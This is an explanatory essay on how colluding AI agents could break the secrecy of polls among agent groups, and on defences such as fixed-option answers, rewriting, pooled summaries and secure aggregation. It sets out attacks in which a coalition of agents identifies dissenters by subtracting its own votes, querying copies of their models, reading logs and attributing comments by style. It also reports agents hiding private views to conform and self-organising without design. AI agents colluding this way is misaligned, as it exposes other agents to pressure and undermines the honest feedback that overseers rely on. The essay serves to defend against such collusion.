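# How colluding AI agents could defeat anonymous polls and secret ballots, and what would keep the votes secret

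## What a secret ballot among AI agents is for and who might attack it

An AI agent is an AI model, in practice nearly always a large language model, that runs with its own instructions, memory and task. Developers increasingly run agents in groups that plan, write code, review one another's work and settle disagreements by discussion or vote. Some agents in a group may be copies, meaning they run the same model and differ only in their instructions or memories. Copies can have different information and reach different answers, but they share habits of reasoning and phrasing to a degree that no two human voters do.

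Agents in a group often publicly go along with a rule that they reject when asked alone. An anonymous poll can reveal that dissent. The organiser, who runs the poll and receives the answers, asks every agent the same question and publishes the answers, or only their total, without names. A secret ballot is meant to stop anyone, including the organiser, from connecting a vote with the voter who cast it. People call both "anonymous", but an agent that answers an ordinary anonymous poll is trusting the organiser not to reveal which answer it gave.

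The Greeks and Romans had secret votes, but *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) dates the modern secret ballot to the Australian colonies in 1856, when all ballot papers were made identical. Until then, each party could print its own, and the size and style of the paper showed how someone was voting. AI agents have a similar problem, because the style of a written answer can identify its author.

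### How a group can misread itself

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but comply with it because each thinks the others accept it. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, traces the psychological research back through Prentice and Miller's 1993 study of college students, who overestimated how comfortable their classmates were with heavy drinking and so kept up a drinking culture that many of them disliked. The state sustains itself because each member who complies makes the norm look more widely supported. Among people it is also fragile. YS cites studies in which telling people what their peers privately thought quickly changed their behaviour, including one on Saudi attitudes to women working outside the home.

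A private poll addresses both halves of the problem. An agent has less reason to pretend when nobody can trace its answer, and a published total replaces each agent's guess about the others with a count. Whether this applies to AI agents depends on whether they fall into pluralistic ignorance at all.

To find out, YS built 100 scenarios in ten areas of life, among them a return-to-office order and a neighbourhood rule against petrol leaf blowers. Each scenario had 20 agents. YS gave 16 of them a private belief against the policy, with reasons, and the other four a belief in favour. The instructions for the 16 opponents also described how popular the policy seemed and gave them the goal of fitting in. Every agent first answered alone, assured that nobody else could see its response. Two rounds of group discussion followed, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. YS counted an opponent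 as conforming if its public statements were neutral or favourable.

All eight models conformed, at rates from 64% (GPT-4o-mini) to 94% (Kimi-K2.7). To test whether the agents fitted in because their instructions told them to, YS removed both the fitting-in goal and the description of what others seemed to think. Conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%, but the models reacted very differently. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 92% to 52%, Kimi-K2.7 hardly changed, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 79% to 89%. Some pressure probably stayed in the instructions, because YS kept the account of who had endorsed the policy, which was written to make dissent look costly.

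Opponents of the policy also underestimated how much of the group agreed with them, which makes this pluralistic ignorance rather than ordinary politeness. After the discussion, YS privately asked opponents running on three of the models what share of the group was against the policy. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimate was 66% among GPT-4o-mini agents, 49% among GPT-4o agents and 42% among Kimi-K2.7 agents.

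To test whether one honest agent could prompt others to object openly, YS inserted a message after the second round from an agent that admitted to serious concerns and asked whether it was alone. YS called the result a cascade if open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points. Cascades followed in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o and in 0% to 26% with the other seven models. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments, where actors unanimously gave a plainly wrong answer, people went along about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time once a single actor dissented. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve language models and found that the first dissenting ally made no significant difference to conformity on average (13.3% without it, 14.1% with it). Relying on one agent to speak up therefore looks like a poor plan, which strengthens the case for counting private answers.

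One of YS's results seems to count against that case, though. In a variant of the experiment, the dissenting agent announced that it had run an anonymous poll and that 80% of the group privately opposed the policy. This set off cascades in only 8% of scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, 25% with GPT-4o, 36% with Llama 3.3 70B and none with Kimi-K2.7. A vaguer message, in which the agent mentioned private talks with several others who shared its concerns, set off cascades more often with GPT-4o (64%) and Llama (47%). YS concludes that agents respond more to social signals than to statistics. It seems at least as plausible that the agents distrusted the figure, because they had no record of the poll and no way to check the result, and the agent announcing it had an obvious interest in the answer. If so, a poll result will move a group only when the group has grounds to trust it.

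The study has two main weaknesses. The larger is that YS assigned the beliefs. The experiment shows how agents behave when they are given an opinion and placed among apparent opponents, but not whether agents form objections of their own and then hide them. The other is that the scoring relied on keywords such as "concerns" or "reasonable". Human raters agreed with it on 82% of the 100 GPT-4o-mini scenarios they checked, and they found about 12 points more conformity. The true rates may therefore be higher than the published ones, although counting neutral statements as conformity is already generous.

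### Judgments that nobody assigned

*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first weakness by letting the agents reach their own decisions. Its 480 scenarios cover matters such as financial compliance, hiring and patient privacy, and each has one correct answer out of three: proceed, block, or send the case for review. Four agents first judged each case in isolation, and the researchers recorded those decisions as the private ones. The agents then saw comments, supposedly from their peers, that hinted at a wrong answer without stating any vote. In one scenario, a bank officer is reviewing a $5 million transfer that has passed through several new anonymous wallets. The right answer is to send it for review, but the agents read that the client's paperwork is complete and that unusual patterns are normal in this line of business.

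Accuracy fell in all nine models. The smallest drop was 12.7 percentage points, for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the largest was 47.8, for Qwen-2.5-7B, which went from 77.0% to 29.2%. In 47% of Qwen-2.5-7B's scenarios, at least three of the four agents answered correctly on their own, but at most one did afterwards. When the comments hinted at nothing, the model's accuracy was 72.8%, so the extra text was not the main cause of the drop.

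Sheshanarayana and colleagues then showed each agent what the others had privately decided. Qwen-2.5-7B recovered to 77.1%, and most of the other models also returned to roughly their starting scores. Llama-3.1-8B fell further, scoring 72.8% alone, 59.8% after the comments and 56.1% after the disclosure. This is a fairly close test of how a private poll could help, but it does not show why accuracy recovered. The researchers point out that most of the recorded decisions were correct, so an agent that merely copied them would have recovered too. The agents also saw the individual decisions of three peers, whereas a secret ballot would release only a total.

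The rate of wrong guesses about the group also doesn't closely match the damage to decisions. Llama-3.1-8B agents misjudged the private majority 74% of the time, yet only 13% of their decisions moved from the right answer to the one the comments hinted at. Qwen-2.5-7B agents misjudged it less often (56%), but 42% of their decisions moved that way. Misperception may explain less of the damage than the paper's title suggests. Because the comments were scripted, these rates are weak evidence of how often live discussion misleads a group.

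*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) provides a third line of evidence, from inside the models. It used factual questions that require an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model must first identify Spain. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer. When an agent gave in, the researchers decoded its internal activations as it answered and checked whether the middle step was still among the 100 words the model was most ready to produce. The step appeared clearly more often than an unrelated control word in three of four models, and in all four when the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer from it. An agent can thus state the majority's answer while still working out the middle step for itself.

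Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it, and questions about places and people's birthplaces are very different from objections to a rule. In a side result relevant to the timing of a poll, Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in to the majority on 8% of questions when they could see their own earlier answer and on 89% when they could not. Llama-3.1-8B agents showed the opposite pattern, giving in on 90% when they could see it and 71% when they could not. For some models at least, it seems wise to collect the private answer before the discussion starts.

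### What changes when the vote is secret

The evidence so far shows that agents answer differently in private and in public, but not that a promise of secrecy changes how they vote. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing a single sentence. An agent with a private preference joined a 20-person meeting that had to choose whether to display bananas or apples, and was told that several colleagues preferred the other fruit. The changed sentence described the ballot either as named and visible to all or as secret. Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to whether the ballot was named, but reacted strongly when the instructions added that the vote would count in its performance review. Four models also conformed more when they would be working with the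 same colleagues again.

The preference was again assigned, and a decision about a fruit bowl has very low stakes. The agents also had no reason to doubt the sentence about secrecy. An agent that distrusts the organiser might still vote as if its name were on the ballot.

Secrecy can only remove pressure, so it does nothing about an agent that the discussion has honestly, if wrongly, persuaded. Psychologists separate normative conformity, where people go along to avoid conflict, from informational conformity, where they take others' opinions as evidence. Bito and colleagues found informational conformity in five of six models, which conformed more when the colleagues had supposedly seen the room. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested conformed, more for informational than for normative reasons, and that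 ten companions often had no more effect than five. Conformity was strong when the group's answer was close to what the model would have said anyway, and negligible when it was far off.

What agents can see of one another during the vote also affects how they vote. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four models proposed answers to graduate-level science questions and voted on them. By default the agents saw neither which model had written an answer nor how the others had voted. When they could see who wrote each answer, three of the four models voted for their own answers more often, and ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions. When they could see the running tally instead, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%, and some agents cited the majority as their reason. "Anonymous voting" in this study means hiding who wrote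 each answer, not who cast each vote, so the study doesn't test ballot secrecy. The tally result applies more directly to secret ballots, and an organiser should keep the count hidden until voting closes.

### Three meanings of a secret vote

Election security researchers developed the terms for judging a secret ballot with human voters in mind. The terms apply reasonably well to AI agents, because their definitions concern what an attacker can learn, whether or not the voters are human.

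Ballot secrecy means that no one can learn from the voting system how an honest voter voted, beyond what the result shows. Keeler and Smyth explain the formal test with two imaginary elections that are identical except that Alice and Bob have swapped votes, so the totals are the same. The ballot is secret if an attacker who studies everything public, from the encrypted ballots to the proof of the count, can do no better than guess which election took place. The result itself can sometimes reveal how people voted. Suppose Alice, Bob and Mallory hold a referendum and the result is two "yes" and one "no". If Mallory voted "no", she knows that the other two voted "yes", and no voting system could have prevented that. If Mallory voted "yes" and can tell how Alice voted without help from Bob, ballot secrecy has failed.

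Receipt-freeness means that a voter cannot prove how it voted, even if it wants to. A voter might want to if someone is buying votes or making threats. In a simple system, each voter encrypts its vote together with a random number and posts the result on a public board. The ballot is secret because outsiders cannot decrypt it, but the voter can give a buyer the random number as a receipt. The buyer then encrypts "no" with the same number and checks whether the output matches what the voter posted.

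Coercion resistance is stronger still, because it lets a voter appear to obey a coercer while voting as it wishes. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which receipt-freeness is not enough. Some paper systems print the candidates in a different random order on each ballot, so a record of which line the voter marked reveals nothing about the vote. A coercer can still order every known opponent to mark the top line. Their votes are then spread randomly among the candidates, and the bloc loses its influence even though nobody learns how any member voted. A coercer can also forbid people to vote or make them surrender their voting credentials. A coercion-resistant system would let them fake compliance in each case.

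Bernhard and colleagues point out that no voting system can protect a voter whom the coercer can watch for the whole voting period. Human voters get a booth, which keeps the coercer from watching. The formal definition of coercion resistance is also not fully settled. Keeler and Smyth mention a survey of four prominent definitions that found only one suitable.

### A poll of forty agents

Suppose an organiser asks 40 agents, ten from each of four model families, whether they object to a rule. Seven agents from each family, 28 in all, form a coalition, meaning that they share information and follow a joint plan to defeat the poll. All 28 answer "no", meaning no objection, whatever each would have said alone. The other 12 agents, three from each family, are outsiders. Nine of them object and three do not.

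Suppose the ballot is perfectly secret and the organiser publishes only an honest count of nine "yes" and 31 "no". An observer with no inside knowledge would put the chance that any particular agent objected at nine in 40. The coalition can subtract its own 28 votes, as Mallory did with hers, and learn that nine of the 12 outsiders objected, so the chance for each outsider is three in four. The anonymity set of an objecting ballot, meaning the agents that could have cast it as far as the attacker knows, has shrunk from 40 to 12. If all 12 outsiders had objected, the coalition would have identified every one of them without attacking the voting system.

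The example assumes that the coalition's members all vote as agreed, which secrecy makes less likely. If some of the 28 privately dislike the rule, as the work on pluralistic ignorance would suggest, they can vote against the coalition unnoticed unless it can make its members prove how they voted.

A coalition like this can form without anyone planning it. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma et al., 2026) describes experiments in which groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families played cooperative games, such as electing a leader, where nobody gained by favouring their own family. When the agents could see one another's family names, they split into factions along those lines, even after the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the real models. The factions appeared in all 24 settings with visible labels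 and in none of the 12 without. In strictly cooperative tasks, the labels also cut the groups' success rate from 96% to 81%. The paper recommends hiding the labels from the agents, which seems a simple precaution for a poll too. It would not rule out a coalition that cuts across families, like the one of 28. In an incident the paper cites from the evaluation group METR, about 700 of some 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles and tasks that nobody had designed.

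### What the attacker may control

Bernhard and colleagues advise anyone designing an election to treat everyone as a potential adversary, including voters, officials, system designers, manufacturers and outside parties. In a poll of agents, the damage attackers can do depends mostly on which of four kinds of access they have.

The first kind of access is to votes, and a coalition always has it. Its members know how they voted, so they can subtract their own votes from the total to learn the combined vote of everyone else. They can also coordinate false answers.

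The organiser may belong to the coalition, or someone may break into the organiser's systems. If those systems receive answers with names attached and strip the names out later, voters outside the coalition have no protection. Encryption alone does not fix this, because anyone who holds the decryption key can open the ballots one at a time. For this reason, the definition of ballot secrecy in Keeler and Smyth assumes that whoever counts the votes follows the rules, and designers prefer to split the key among several parties.

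Logs are a bigger problem for agents than for people. A person in a polling booth leaves no transcript of their thoughts, but an agent usually runs on someone else's machine, and the operator can store its instructions, written reasoning and answer. Bernhard and colleagues raise a milder form of this worry when they note that it is hard to assure voters that official voting equipment retains nothing. An attacker with complete and current logs is in the same position as a coercer who watches the voter throughout. The attacker might not even need the agent's answer if the kind of reading that Ni and Zou took from activations could be made to work for opinions. That is speculation for now, since their method recovered unspoken facts, and a weak reading was inconclusive.

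Colluding AI agents can include copies of a voter's own model, which has no counterpart in human elections. The coalition of 28 includes seven copies of every outsider's model. It can give one of them the poll question, along with whatever it knows about an outsider's instructions and memories, and use the answer to predict that outsider's vote. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, because the coalition does not know everything the outsider knows. Ballot secrecy cannot prevent this attack, because it does not rely on the ballot.

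Small gains like this add up. If the coalition learns from a leaked log that two particular outsiders answered "no", then nine of the other ten must have objected, and its confidence that any given one of them objected rises from 75% to 90%.

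## Asking the question so that answers do not identify their authors

Much of a poll's secrecy depends on what form of answer the organiser allows. The organiser can offer fixed options such as "yes" and "no", invite a comment of a sentence or two, or let each agent explain its answer at length. The wording of an answer may reveal which agent wrote it, even if the voting system never links ballots to voters.

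A single answer chosen from fixed options tells an attacker almost nothing about who gave it, because every "yes" looks the same. Several such answers can identify a voter if the organiser publishes each voter's answers side by side. Singling out one of 12 outsiders takes about 3.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 12), where one bit is the answer to an evenly split yes-or-no question. Four such questions have 16 possible patterns of answers, which is enough in principle. A coalition that can guess how an outsider would answer three harmless questions, for instance by asking a copy of that outsider, can look for that pattern and read the fourth answer next to it. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, recall that earlier researchers did much the same to people, using a handful of preferences to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film-review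 profiles. An organiser with several questions should therefore collect and publish the answers to each one separately.

Written comments add clues about who wrote them, through style and content. Style, meaning habits of wording, punctuation and structure, mostly points to a model family. Identifying authors by style is called stylometry. A comment that mentions a fact only one agent knew, or a task only one agent had, points to that agent however it is phrased.

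Limiting the length of comments does more to hide a writer's style than to hide identifying facts, because ten words show few habits of phrasing but can easily include such a fact. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that the best model identified who wrote 14% of human-written stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

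### Style and the model family

Removing names from AI-written text does little to hide which model wrote it. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system in which several agents assess political statements, such as that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without eliminating many jobs. Four commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large) each analysed 55 statements five times under the same instructions, with their identities hidden. Texts from two other models, Qwen and Llama, formed a fifth class labelled "unknown". Dietrich trained T5-base, a small language model, to sort the texts into the five classes.

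The scores are in Macro F1, which counts every class equally and falls when a classifier misses a class's texts or assigns it texts from other classes. A perfect score is 1. T5-base scored 0.991 on statements outside its training set and 0.978 on 24 more that Dietrich had held back. Claude chose among only the four commercial families, so guessing would have scored about 0.25. It scored 0.705 without examples and 0.996 after seeing 40 labelled ones.

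The result for the "unknown" class does not show how T5-base would classify texts from a model absent from its training data, because T5-base appears to have trained on texts from the same two models that it later had to label "unknown". Dietrich also generated the texts at a low temperature, which makes a model's wording less random, and notes that higher temperatures might blur the differences.

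A coalition could easily gather the training material. Dietrich's classifier reached 0.977 with about 440 texts, or 88 for each class. The coalition of 28 in the earlier example has seven copies from every family, so each copy would need to write only 13 practice answers to supply that many per family. If they all answered the actual poll question, the practice texts would be a closer match than Dietrich's were.

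In an earlier study, *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite. They gave ten models 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500, and asked them to pick each text's author from a list of the same ten models. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

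The lack of examples probably explains much of the difference, given how far Claude's score rose in Dietrich's study once it was given some. The kind of text matters too. Dietrich's models all performed one narrow task in one format, so the main thing that varied between two analyses of the same statement was the model. Bai and colleagues used stories, technical explanations and opinion essays, written at a higher temperature. They also asked for exact model names, some of which were too new for the models to recognize. GPT-5 once wrote that "gpt-5" was not a real name. But asking for model families instead didn't help in a small preliminary test, so the names cannot be the whole explanation.

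Other work suggests that a model's ability to recognise its own writing depends heavily on the test. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that success varies with the subject and with how the researchers present the task, and that models tend to claim whichever text they think is better. Training on some versions of the task improved performance on others. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) cites further work in which prompt wording and text length changed the outcome.

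Newer models don't need the examples. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models who had written each text, without giving them examples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, the best of these models was right for 35%. Exact versions remain hard to identify. Fable 5.2 named the exact version correctly for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The near-chance results of 2025 are therefore out of date for identifying the three largest developers, but not for identifying exact versions.

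A coalition also has an easier task than the models in that study, because it knows which model families are taking part. It could still blame the wrong agent. The three strongest models each attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. In a group containing both, a Claude agent could be blamed for a Kimi agent's objection.

It is less clear whether style can also distinguish copies of one model. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) compared about three million texts and found that those from a single model resembled one another more than human texts did. When their classifiers made mistakes, they mostly confused closely related models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This suggests that copies could be hard to tell apart. But each agent's own instructions and memories can give it a distinct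 style.

Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, found that AI agents had recognisable writing styles on Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write the posts. A simple classifier picked the right author out of 50 agents 89.6% of the time, against 45.8% for 50 Reddit users. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. When the classifier had only eight measures of style, such as sentence length and how often the author hedged, it still picked the right agent 48.6% of the time and the right Reddit user 14.7% of the time. The researchers did not know which models or instructions the agents used, so some of the differences between the agents' styles may come from their model families. Still, an organiser shouldn't assume that three copies of a model with different roles and histories write alike.

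### Content and the individual agent

The Moltbook classifier did much better with the agents' full vocabulary than with style alone, probably in part because vocabulary reveals an agent's topics. The better evidence on content clues concerns human authors.

Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, condensed each user's posts into a profile and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to work out who they were. It correctly identified 226 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. In a test closer to a workplace poll, the agent read partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists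 about their past research. It appears to have identified nine, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

Authors can also give themselves away by the problems they choose and how they frame them. In the main comparison in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), Gloire and Mitra gave a model only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and asked it to choose the author from five candidates in the same field. The model was right 42% of the time, against 11% for 20 graduate researchers who judged five papers each. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the human figure is oddly low and guessing is probably the fairer baseline. An abstract also keeps some of its author's phrasing, so the test does not completely separate content from style.

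Gloire and Mitra also found that when the other candidates came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist of about two names included the true author 84% of the time. When the candidates worked on similar problems, that fell to between 52% and 62%, even though some of the shortlists were longer. Agents with overlapping tasks should therefore be harder to tell apart than agents with a strict division of labour. Gloire and Mitra found too that combining two models' guesses barely improved on the better model alone, and that having one model revise the other's guesses made them worse. A coalition of 28 may therefore be hardly better than a single agent at identifying a comment's author from the text, and its advantage comes from what its members know about who did what.

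Desai and colleagues show more clearly how much one telling detail can add. Among 1,559 published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer 80% of the time when the review cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the time when it did not. The model's confidence also tended to indicate which of its answers were right. Across the recently published texts in the study, 87% of the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were correct. An attacker could therefore target only the dissenters it was sure it had identified.

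Unlike the writers in these studies, most agents have no public profile to search for and no body of signed work in a model's training data. But the members of a coalition work alongside the outsiders and can often see the task list, shared files and past messages. I expect this information to be at least as easy to exploit as the open web, and probably easier, but none of these studies tested that.

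### Narrowing twelve suspects to one

The earlier example has 12 outsiders, three from each model family, and nine of them object to the rule. Suppose the rule forbids agents from rerunning a failed job without approval, and the organiser publishes one objector's comment.

The coalition knows that none of its own members wrote the comment, so its anonymity set starts at 12. If the style points to one family, that leaves three likely authors. If the coalition is right about the family 98% of the time, each of those three has about a 33% chance of being the author, and each of the other nine has about a 0.2% chance. If the comment mentions that the wait for approval delayed Tuesday's payroll export by six hours, and only one outsider worked on that export, the set falls to one even without the style evidence.

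Less distinctive facts can still identify an author when combined with other clues. For example, four outsiders, one from each family, might all have worked on payroll. If an answer mentions payroll, any of the four could have written it. But if its style also points to a family with three outsiders, only one of them has worked on payroll, and that agent must be the author.

Style alone can also expose dissenters when all of them comment. Suppose each of the nine objectors writes one comment and the coalition attributes every comment to the right family. Only three outsiders do not object, and there are four families, so in at least one family every outsider objects. The coalition will count three objecting comments from that family and know that all three of its outsiders object, even though it cannot tell which of them wrote which comment.

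(If the comments carry no link to the ballots, an agent that votes "no" can still write a critical comment, which makes this inference less certain. In practice, most critical comments will probably come from agents that object.)

### Fixed options and what they miss

The surest defence against stylometry is to accept no free text. Each agent chooses from a fixed list, and the software discards everything else, including explanations and odd formatting, which an agent could also use to mark its answer deliberately.

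The organiser learns that nine agents object but not why, so it does not learn, for example, that the approval queue is delaying payroll. Letting agents choose from a fixed list of reasons recovers some of this information, though it cannot reveal a problem that the organiser did not think to list. Each reason must also be one that several agents could plausibly give. "Approval takes too long" is safe if most agents wait for approvals, but "The rule disrupts payroll" almost certainly identifies the payroll agent.

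### Rewriting comments

An organiser that wants comments can have a separate model rewrite them before anyone else reads them. The easiest step is to standardise the punctuation, which ordinary software can do. Desai and colleagues report that the strongest models associated curly quotation marks and a missing Oxford comma with GPT, a mixture of curly and straight quotation marks with Gemini, and spaces around dashes with Claude. The models also associated charitable treatment of opposing views with Claude and hedged claims with GPT, and ordinary software cannot remove those habits.

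In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) went further with human authors. Their system describes a writer's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five samples, then has a language model rewrite the text without those traits. This cut an attribution model's F1 score from 66 to 26 out of 100 on posts by ten bloggers, and from 77 to 21 on reviews by nine people. When an attacker retrained its model on rewritten reviews, the score rose to 35, well above chance.

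To use the right style profile, the rewriter must know who wrote the comment, which is a problem in a secret poll. Khan and colleagues also tried asking for a neutral style without a profile. This worked about as well, with scores of 24 for the blogs and 23 for the reviews, although it distorted the blog posts somewhat more. Ordinary paraphrasing left more of the signal, with scores of 37 and 29. An organiser should therefore ask for a neutral style and leave out the profiles.

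Plain paraphrasing hid authorship even less in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026), where Zhang and Zhang tried to pick out one journalist's articles from a set in which half were by others. It lowered the attacker's F1 score only from 0.827 to 0.762. Rewriting that targeted the clues the attacker had used lowered it to 0.561, which the researchers describe as close to random. The attacker's score before any rewriting rose from 0.674 with ten sample articles by the journalist to 0.827 with 500. Agents that have shared a message board for months have many samples of one another's writing.

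All these authors were people, and the results may overstate how well rewriting works when the authors are models. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that after another model had paraphrased a text or translated it into Chinese, classifiers could still tell which model had produced it, about as accurately as with the originals. The rewriting model was not told to use a neutral style, so the experiment does not directly test the better method. But it does suggest that part of a model's signature is in what it includes and in what order, which a faithful paraphrase keeps.

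Content clues are even harder to remove, because the rewriter has to preserve the meaning, and the identifying fact is part of it. An answer that mentions payroll will still mention it in a neutral style. The results in Desai and colleagues fit this explanation. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the authors' style while keeping the content. For private peer reviews, attribution fell from about 41% to about 15%. For scientific papers, where the research itself is a strong clue to who did it, Opus 5.5 named an author of 34.7% before the rewriting and 31.4% afterwards.

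A rewriter could instead make the facts vaguer, for example by calling the payroll export "a routine job". To do this, it would have to identify which facts were distinctive, and that depends on what information every other agent has. Giving the rewriter the full list of tasks would help, but it would also create one more system that could identify who wrote each answer.

Rewriting can also change a comment's meaning. The rewritten texts from Khan and colleagues scored about 0.7 for similarity of meaning, where 1 means identical. In one of their examples, a blogger's remark about an article on human stupidity became one about human behaviour patterns. Such softening matters in a poll about dissent, where "this rule is dangerous" could become "this rule raises some concerns". Letting the agent check the new version before submitting it would catch the worst cases. Rewriting would not protect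 anonymity if the coalition controlled the rewriter or could read its logs, since the rewriter receives every comment in its original form.

### Pooling comments into a summary

The organiser can also have a model summarise all the comments together and publish only the summary. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* found that summarising weakened attribution more than paraphrasing or translation did, even though each summary covered only one text. A summary of nine comments should hide style better, because it merges several authors' choices about what to include. Publishing only the summary also prevents the coalition from counting the comments from each model family.

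A summary can still repeat the detail about payroll. The usual remedy is to report only points that several agents made, say three or more. The coalition can weaken this threshold by submitting comments of its own. If two of its members make a point they expect a particular outsider to make, and the point appears in the summary, they know somebody else made it too. The organiser can make this harder by grouping points into broad themes, so that the payroll delay counts as one of several complaints about slow approvals.

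Pooling gives the organiser less detail and makes the result harder to check. An agent whose objection is missing cannot easily tell whether the summariser left it out under the rules, misunderstood it or dropped it on purpose. Broad themes also give readers less reason to change their minds than a concrete account of something that went wrong.

An objection that only one agent can make is the hardest to handle. It may be the most valuable comment in the poll, because nobody else saw the rule fail, but a threshold removes it and publishing it identifies the author. The best an organiser can do is keep comments optional and separate from the vote, and warn agents before they write that rewording a comment won't hide who wrote it if it contains a fact only that agent knows. The payroll agent can then vote "yes" with a fixed option and decide for itself whether sharing its evidence is worth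 being identified.

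## Adding up the votes without seeing them

An organiser that collects fixed-option answers under the agents' names can read each agent's answer, but it only needs to know how many agents object. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the organiser learn the sum of the votes without learning any single vote. Each agent writes its vote as a number, 1 for "yes" (it objects) and 0 for "no", and disguises the number before sending it.

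*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes an influential version designed for federated learning, in which many devices train one model together by sending a server their updates instead of their data. In a test with 500 participants, each submitting 100,000 numbers, the server needed about two seconds of computing when nobody dropped out. An agent in a poll submits one number, so computing time is hardly an obstacle.

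### Masks that cancel out

Suppose three agents vote 1, 0 and 1. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100, so 202 becomes 2 and −132 becomes 68. Each pair of agents agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. Agents 1 and 2 share the mask 37, agents 1 and 3 share 52, and agents 2 and 3 share 81. In each pair, the lower-numbered agent adds the mask to its vote and the other subtracts it.

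| Agent | Vote | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | + 37 + 52 | 90 |
| 2 | 0 | − 37 + 81 | 44 |
| 3 | 1 | − 52 − 81 | 68 |

The organiser adds 90, 44 and 68 to get 202, which is 2 modulo 100. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so only the sum of the votes remains. The organiser can't work out agent 1's vote from the 90, because it could equally well be a 1 with masks adding up to 89 or a 0 with masks adding up to 90.

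If agent 3 joins the organiser and hands over its two masks, the organiser can reduce agent 1's number to 38 and agent 2's to 63. These add up to 101, which wraps around to 1, so the organiser learns that one of the two objected but not which. In the poll of 40 agents, a coalition of 28 can remove its own masks in the same way, but each of the 12 outsiders still has 11 masks that the coalition doesn't know.

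The agents can agree on masks without meeting in private. Each publishes a public key and keeps a matching private key. If two agents each combine their own private key with the other's public key, they get the same number, which an onlooker cannot compute.

### Agents that drop out

If agent 3 goes offline before sending its number, the organiser has only 90 and 44, which add up to 34. Agents 1 and 2 could correct the total by revealing the masks they shared with agent 3. Subtracting 52 and 81 from 34 gives −99, or 1, the correct total for the two remaining votes. But one of them might also fail before replying, so in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each agent splits the private key behind its masks into shares and gives one to every other agent in advance. A set number of shares, called the threshold, is enough to rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it.

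This repair can expose an agent's vote. If agent 3 was merely slow, its masked vote of 68 may arrive after the organiser has learned the masks 52 and 81. Adding the masks back gives 201, which reduces to 1, so the organiser learns agent 3's vote. A dishonest organiser could do this on purpose by pretending that agent 3 had dropped out.

The solution is a second mask that belongs to one agent alone. If agent 3 also adds a private mask of 15, it sends 83 instead of 68, and removing the shared masks leaves 16, which doesn't reveal the vote to anyone who doesn't know the 15. Agent 3 distributes shares of this private mask too. The other agents will help the organiser remove either the shared masks of an agent that dropped out or the private mask of one that voted, but never both for the same agent.

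The organiser might still tell some agents that agent 3 had dropped out and others that it had voted, to collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, the agents sign the list of those that voted and release no shares until enough of them have signed the same list.

The number of signatures and shares required, called the threshold, depends on the size of the coalition. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that votes stay secret from a cheating organiser if twice the threshold exceeds the number of agents plus the number of colluders. With 40 agents and 28 colluders, the threshold must be at least 35. Two contradictory lists could not then both get enough signatures, because each would need at least seven of the 12 outsiders, and an outsider signs only one list. The paper's standard setting of just over two-thirds, which is 27 in a group of 40, would be too low. The 28 colluders would hold enough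 shares to rebuild both masks of every outsider, and an organiser working with them could read all 12 votes.

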